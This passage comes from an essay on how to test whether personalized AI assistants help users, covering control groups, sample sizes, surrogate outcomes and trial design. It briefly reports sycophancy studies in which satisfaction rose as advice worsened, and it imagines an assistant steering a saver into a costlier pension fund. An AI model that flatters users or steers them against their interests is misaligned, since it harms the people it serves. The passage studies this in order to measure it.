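| A wrong profile harms | 66 | 62 | 66 |

The last row shows why the trial still needs a generic group. Students do four points better with their own profile than with someone else's, yet personalization adds nothing. *Unlocking Latent Personalization in LLMs* (2026) reports a milder version of this problem. When a model wrote text on a user's behalf, its word overlap with the user's own text was 0.42 using that user's profile and 0.34 using another user's. On most measures of this kind, an average profile of all users did better than another user's profile. Comparing only own and swapped profiles would therefore have exaggerated the benefit of personalization.

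The result also depends on whose profile the researcher swaps in. *PRIME* (2025) replaced users' profiles with those of people ranging from very similar to very different, and performance fell in every case. Swapping in a similar person's profile tests whether individual details matter, while a very different person's is more likely to do harm. In a trial with real users, the researcher should swap only preferences such as the length of answers or the amount of help, because a wrong name would reveal the swap and wrong information about allergies could injure somebody.

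Simulated tests suggest that part of a profile's apparent benefit does not depend on the profile being the user's own. *Less Is Personal* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much a profile raised the probability that a model would produce a user's real answer. On the paper's scale, the gain was 0.041 with the user's own records and 0.024 with other people's records on similar subjects, so nearly 60% of the gain came from having relevant examples, regardless of who wrote them. When the whole profile was replaced with another person's, the gain fell to 0.005.

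AI judges need the same check. *UXBench Pro* (Hong, Lei and colleagues, 2026) had a judge compare personalized and generic answers from seven assistants. The judge preferred the personalized answer 37.5% of the time without the user's profile and 45.2% with it. Scrambling the profile removed 57% of that rise, so the remaining 43% came from giving the judge a profile of any kind. A developer who looked only at the rise would have credited all of it to a better fit and missed that generic answers still won overall.

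A long conversation can influence an assistant as much as a stored profile does. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), a study of sycophancy, therefore varies the two separately. It pairs each profile condition (none, matching or mismatched) with different earlier conversations, including one on analytical subjects and one that fits the wrong person.

### Learning styles and the crossover test

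Personalization is worthwhile only if different people need different things. Many teachers have believed in "learning styles", the theory that some students learn best from pictures and others from speech or text, and that teaching should match each student's style. Companies sell tests to identify these styles, and one review counted 71 competing schemes.

Pashler, McDaniel and colleagues (2008), in *Learning Styles*, set out what an experiment would have to do to support the theory:

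1. Sort the learners into groups by style.
2. Randomly assign the members of each group to one of at least two teaching methods.
3. Give everyone the same test.
4. Show that the method that works best for one group is not the one that works best for another.

The pattern in the last step is a crossover interaction. (It has nothing to do with the crossover design of the Harvard experiment, in which each student tried both methods.)

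An invented example with the statistics tutor illustrates such a crossover. Half the class is weak in algebra, and the tutor either shows students the next step early or makes them attempt it first.

| Average exam score | Early help | Attempt first |
|---|---|---|
| Weak in algebra | **64** | 56 |
| Strong in algebra | 66 | **74** |

Giving the whole class either method produces an average of 65. Matching the method to the student produces (64 + 74) ÷ 2 = 69, so personalization adds four points.

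Now suppose the tutor sorts students by what they like instead:

| Average exam score | Early help | Attempt first |
|---|---|---|
| Dislike being stuck | 62 | **64** |
| Enjoy a puzzle | 60 | **72** |

Attempting first is better for both groups. If everyone does it, the average score is 68. Matching the method to students' tastes lowers the average to (62 + 72) ÷ 2 = 67. But a researcher who compared matched students with mismatched ones would find averages of 67 and 62, and might conclude that matching adds five points. The right comparison is with the best single method for everyone, so a developer should not test personalization against a weak generic assistant.

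Pashler and colleagues found plenty of evidence that people have preferences about how they study, but almost none that matching those preferences improves learning. They describe experiments in which Massa and Mayer gave students a computer lesson on electronics with help screens that used either text or diagrams. Students' stated preferences predicted which kind of help they chose, but students who received their preferred kind did not learn more. Massa and Mayer sorted the students in almost 20 ways, and none showed one group learning more from text and another learning more from diagrams. The one study that seemed to support matching classified only about a third of its students and excluded some unusual scores without explaining why.

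Clinton-Lisell and Litzinger (2024), in *Is it really a neuromyth?*, later combined 21 studies with 1,712 learners. Instruction matched to learning styles beat unmatched instruction by 0.31 SD (95% interval 0.05 to 0.57), but only 26% of the learning measures showed a crossover. The puzzle example above shows how both results can be true. Only five of the studies met the reviewers' quality standards. An earlier review, *The Modality-Specific Learning Style Hypothesis*, had found no overall gain from matching.

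None of this counts against adapting to what a student knows. Pashler and colleagues accept that the best method often depends on prior knowledge, as in the algebra example.

### How many users a trial needs

For a trial with two equal groups, a researcher can estimate the number of people needed in each group with

n = 15.7 ÷ d²

where d is the true effect in standard deviations. The 15.7 is 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)². The 1.96 comes from testing for a difference in either direction at the 5% level, and the 0.84 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it exists.

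| True effect | People in each group |
|---|---|
| 0.30 SD | 174 |
| 0.15 SD | 698 |
| 0.05 SD | 6,280 |

Detecting an effect one-sixth as large takes 36 times as many people. This is a particular problem for measuring personalization, because a good generic assistant leaves less room for improvement than no assistant does.

By this formula, even the Taipei trial was small. It analysed 770 pupils, about 385 in each group, which is enough to detect an effect of 0.20 SD reliably. If the true effect is 0.15 SD, a trial of that size would find a significant result only about 55% of the time. Trials that only just reach significance also tend to overestimate the effect. The 95% interval for the main estimate runs from about 0.02 to 0.28 SD, so the benefit could be tiny or almost twice the estimate.

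Testing students before the trial reduces the number needed, because the researcher can adjust for each student's starting level. If the earlier and later scores have a correlation of r, the required number falls to 1 − r² times the original. With a correlation of 0.7, it falls from 698 to 356.

Assigning whole classes rather than individuals raises the numbers. Classmates share a teacher and tend to get similar results, so 25 pupils from one class provide less information than 25 from different classes. The researcher has to multiply the sample by

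1 + (m − 1) × ICC

where m is the class size and ICC, the intraclass correlation, is the share of the variation in scores that lies between classes. With 25 pupils per class and an ICC of 0.1, the multiplier is 3.4, and 174 pupils per group become about 593. Chung and colleagues avoided this cost by assigning individual pupils, although friends in different groups could then have compared notes.

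Finding out who benefits is harder still, because detecting a difference in effect between two equally common kinds of user takes about four times as many people as detecting an overall effect of the same size. In Taipei, personalization raised beginners' scores by 0.215 SD and those of pupils who already knew some Python by only 0.008 SD. The p-values for the two groups imply that this difference is only about one and a half times its standard error, so it could easily be chance. If it is real, the fixed sequence may already have suited the more experienced pupils.

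Judging whether personalization helped a particular person requires many measurements of that person. *Can LLMs Make (Personalized) Access Control Decisions?* (2025) tested AI models that decided whether to allow access requests on a user's behalf. Personalization raised agreement with users' own decisions by an average of 4.0 percentage points for one model and 2.6 for another. Agreement rose by 54.55 points for one user and fell by 33 for another. Some people may really have been worse off, but agreement on six more decisions out of eleven would produce that rise, and with so few decisions per person, chance alone can cause large swings.

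### Predicting slow outcomes from early ones

Even a large trial takes years if the outcome is a pension or a career. Technology companies usually run experiments for two weeks or less, according to a report that Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025) quote in *The Surrogate Index*. Their method combines several early measures, or surrogates, into one prediction of the later outcome:

1. Find records of earlier people that include both the early measures and the final outcome.
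2. Use those records to fit a formula that predicts the outcome from the early measures and from what people were like at the start. Its prediction is the surrogate index.
3. Run the new trial and collect the same early measures.
4. Calculate the index for every participant and compare the averages of the two groups.

Suppose a university's records show that each extra point in the statistics exam predicts 0.5 points in the following course, and each weekly hour of practice without a tutor predicts 2 points. The personalized tutor raises exam scores by four points but cuts independent practice by half an hour a week:

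predicted effect = 0.5 × 4 + 2 × (−0.5) = 1 point

The exam by itself would have predicted a gain of two.

The method depends on three assumptions. The groups in the trial must be comparable once the researcher adjusts for measured differences, which random assignment ensures. The whole effect of the assistant must pass through the early measures, with no hidden factor that influences both those measures and the outcome. And the link between early measures and outcome must be the same in the new trial as in the old records. A researcher who has only the trial data and the old records cannot test these assumptions.

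Athey and colleagues therefore tried the method on a Californian job-training programme whose long-term results they already had. They set aside the later results from one site, Riverside, and predicted them using data from three others. An estimate based on employment, earnings and welfare payments in the first year and a half came close to the true effect over nine years. They propose a library of indices that have passed such tests, because an index that works for one job-training programme may not work for another, and is even less certain to work for a chatbot.

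### When the early measure improves and people do worse

Heart attack survivors who have frequent extra heartbeats are more likely to die suddenly, and in the 1980s doctors gave many of them drugs that suppressed those beats. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested whether this saved lives. Researchers first confirmed that the drugs suppressed the patients' extra beats, which was the early measure of success, and then randomly assigned the patients to a drug or a placebo.

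NEJM Journal Watch (1991) reports that after an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on two of the drugs (8.3%) had died, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5%). The American College of Cardiology's *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (2010) advises against both drugs for patients with few or no symptoms. The researchers did not know how the drugs had caused the extra deaths, but it must have been through some effect that counting heartbeats did not detect.

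The same thing could happen with the saver and her two pension funds. Suppose a personalized assistant persuades her to save 10% more each year, and the developer uses her savings rate as the surrogate. In the cheaper fund, this would raise her pension from about £196,000 to £216,000, so the surrogate predicts a gain of £20,000. But the assistant also steers her to the fund with the higher fee, where she ends up with about £176,000, a loss of £20,000. An index that included fees would have caught the problem, which is a good reason to use several early measures and consider every way an assistant might affect the outcome.

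### Satisfaction as an early measure

Developers already have satisfaction scores, so they would like to use them as a surrogate for the outcome. To justify this, they need to show that changes to the assistant that raise satisfaction also improve the outcome. Showing that satisfied users do better isn't enough, because good students may enjoy a tutor more and also get better marks whichever tutor they have.

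To find out whether satisfaction predicts learning, a developer would need a set of past experiments that each measured a change's effect on both. If the changes that raised satisfaction most were usually those that raised learning most, the developer could use satisfaction to predict how the next change of the same kind would affect learning. Twenty experiments would give a rough idea, but one or two would not.

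So far, satisfaction has been a poor guide to whether users benefit. In the 19-university trial, AI tools raised learning without raising satisfaction, and in the sycophancy experiments, satisfaction rose as advice got worse. Engagement has a mixed record. Chung and colleagues found that pupils with personalized problems spent more time and made more attempts, and a statistical analysis linked nearly all of their exam gain to this extra effort. Time on the tutor would have been a good surrogate there, but engagement would not have shown the gain in the university trial.

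Personalization is also likely to break the link between users' satisfaction and how well the assistant serves them. Athey and colleagues give the example of a company that uses clicks on an advertisement to predict sales. Clicks predict sales well when the advertisements are informative, but clickbait gets clicks from people who have no interest in the product. Satisfaction with a generic assistant may likewise depend mostly on good answers, while a personalized one can satisfy users by agreeing with them or seeming attentive. The developer would have to validate satisfaction as a measure again on personalized assistants.

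### Comparison groups that last

A developer can check early predictions by leaving a small group of users on the generic assistant for a year or more. For a service with a million users, 2% is 20,000 people, enough to detect quite small effects. Both groups should receive all other updates at the same time, or the developer will be comparing an old model with a new one.

A lasting comparison group matters more for memory than for most features. An assistant that knows ten things about a user after a week may know hundreds after a year, some of them out of date. Any novelty also wears off. Users should know about the experiment and be free to leave it, but the developer should still count anyone who switches as part of their original group. Otherwise, the most dissatisfied users would skew the comparison by moving between groups.

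If the aim is learning, users have to take the final test without the assistant, as participants did in the Turkish and 19-university trials. Chung and colleagues gave their exam on paper, supervised it in person and hired outside graders. For other skills, the test might be to draw up a budget alone or have a difficult conversation without a script.

Dropouts can distort even a well-randomized trial. Suppose each group starts with 100 students, of whom 80 would score 70 and 20 would score 40 with either tutor. All the students with the personalized tutor stay, and they average 64. Ten of the lower-scoring students with the generic tutor leave, and the remaining 90 average 66.7. The personalized tutor appears to lower scores by almost three points only because more of its lower-scoring students stayed.

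In the GCSE trial, 929 pupils took the first test and 644 took the last. The control group lost 33.2% of its pupils and the tutor group lost 27.7%, so differences in who stayed could have inflated or reduced the reported benefit. Chung and colleagues enrolled 1,047 pupils and analysed 770, excluding those who dropped out or were suspected of cheating, among others. Losses did not differ significantly between their groups, which is reassuring, but different kinds of pupil could still have left each group. The best remedy is to test people even after they leave. If that isn't possible, researchers can report how the result would change if the missing students had done unusually well or badly.

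### Benchmarks without memory and assistants in use

Running a benchmark may not spare a developer most of this work, because benchmarks usually put each question to a model with no memory, while people mostly use assistants that know something about them. Wang, Ho and Koyejo (2025), in *The inadequacy of offline large language model evaluations*, tested how much this difference matters. They asked 400 ChatGPT users and 400 Gemini users to paste 13 prompts into their own accounts, and put the same prompts repeatedly to the underlying models without user history.

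When asked to recommend five companies, the models without memory included Tesla 93% of the time, while those in users' accounts included it 35% of the time. Answers to factual questions also varied. For one medical question with four options, the models gave all four answers across different people's accounts.

Wang and colleagues also gave the models profiles or conversation histories of invented users and ran a benchmark of 514 knowledge questions ten times. Scores varied between these users by about 3.7 percentage points, the gap between the first and fifth models on a public leaderboard. A ranking of models tested without memory may therefore not apply to a particular person's assistant.

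The field results cannot show how much of the difference came from personalization. Chat products have hidden instructions and features that the bare models lack, and the researchers had chosen factual questions on which answers already varied. Researchers could isolate the effect of memory by having the same people ask each question with memory on and off, in random order. More varied answers are also not necessarily better. If an assistant recommends a local bakery instead of Tesla, the suggestion may be thoughtful or random.

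Profiles may also become less useful as a conversation goes on. In the UXBench Pro tests, the AI judge preferred personalized answers half the time at the start of a conversation but 40% of the time after four or more exchanges, perhaps because the user had by then revealed what mattered. A benchmark of single questions would not show this decline. Benchmarks are still an inexpensive way to find faults, such as a profile that makes a model less accurate, before a trial.

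### A trial of one personalized tutor

To detect a gain of 0.15 SD from personalization, the university with the two statistics tutors would need 698 students per group, or 356 with a good pretest. Allowing for 15% to drop out raises the 356 to about 420, so three groups need 1,260 students, and several universities might have to recruit together.

1. **Preparation.** Students learn that the tutor may use their own notes, another student's notes or none, and agree to take part. They sit a first test. For two weeks they all use the same tutor, which records how much help each one needs and prefers but doesn't yet act on it.
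2. **Assignment.** A computer randomly assigns students within each class to a tutor with their own notes, a tutor with another student's notes, or the generic tutor. All three run on the same model, use the student's real name and respect any disability needs.
3. **The swap.** Students whose notes call for early help get notes from someone who should attempt problems first, and the reverse. Together with the own-notes group, this fills in all four cells of the crossover table.
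4. **The generic tutor.** It uses the best single method the university knows, which is to ask for an attempt before helping.
5. **Main outcome.** After ten weeks, students take a supervised exam without any tutor. It includes unfamiliar data, so drilling old papers won't help much, and the markers do not know who was in which group.
6. **Other measures.** The university records satisfaction, hours of use and independent practice. It also uses past students' records to predict marks in the following course.
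7. **Follow-up.** Students in the own-notes and generic groups keep their tutors for another year, and the university compares their real marks in the next course with the prediction. The swapped group gets its own notes after the first exam.
8. **Safeguards.** An independent panel reviews a short test after five weeks and can stop any version that is clearly harming students. The university pays students who leave the course to sit the final exam anyway.

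The university publishes its analysis plan before the trial starts. The main analysis compares the own-notes group with the generic group and counts every student in the group the computer chose. The trial can detect a difference in benefit between two equally common kinds of student only if it is about 0.30 SD or more, so the crossover table will miss smaller differences.

Suppose students whose tutor has notes about them average 66.8 in the exam, and those with the generic tutor average 65.0. If the standard deviation is 12 points, the 1.8-point gain is 0.15 SD, with a 95% interval of about 0.5 to 3.1 points. If students whose tutor has notes about someone else average 65.1, the tutor's knowledge of each student probably produced the gain. If they average 66.7, almost any notes would have worked as well, and the university could look for a way to get the same gain without storing information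 about its students.
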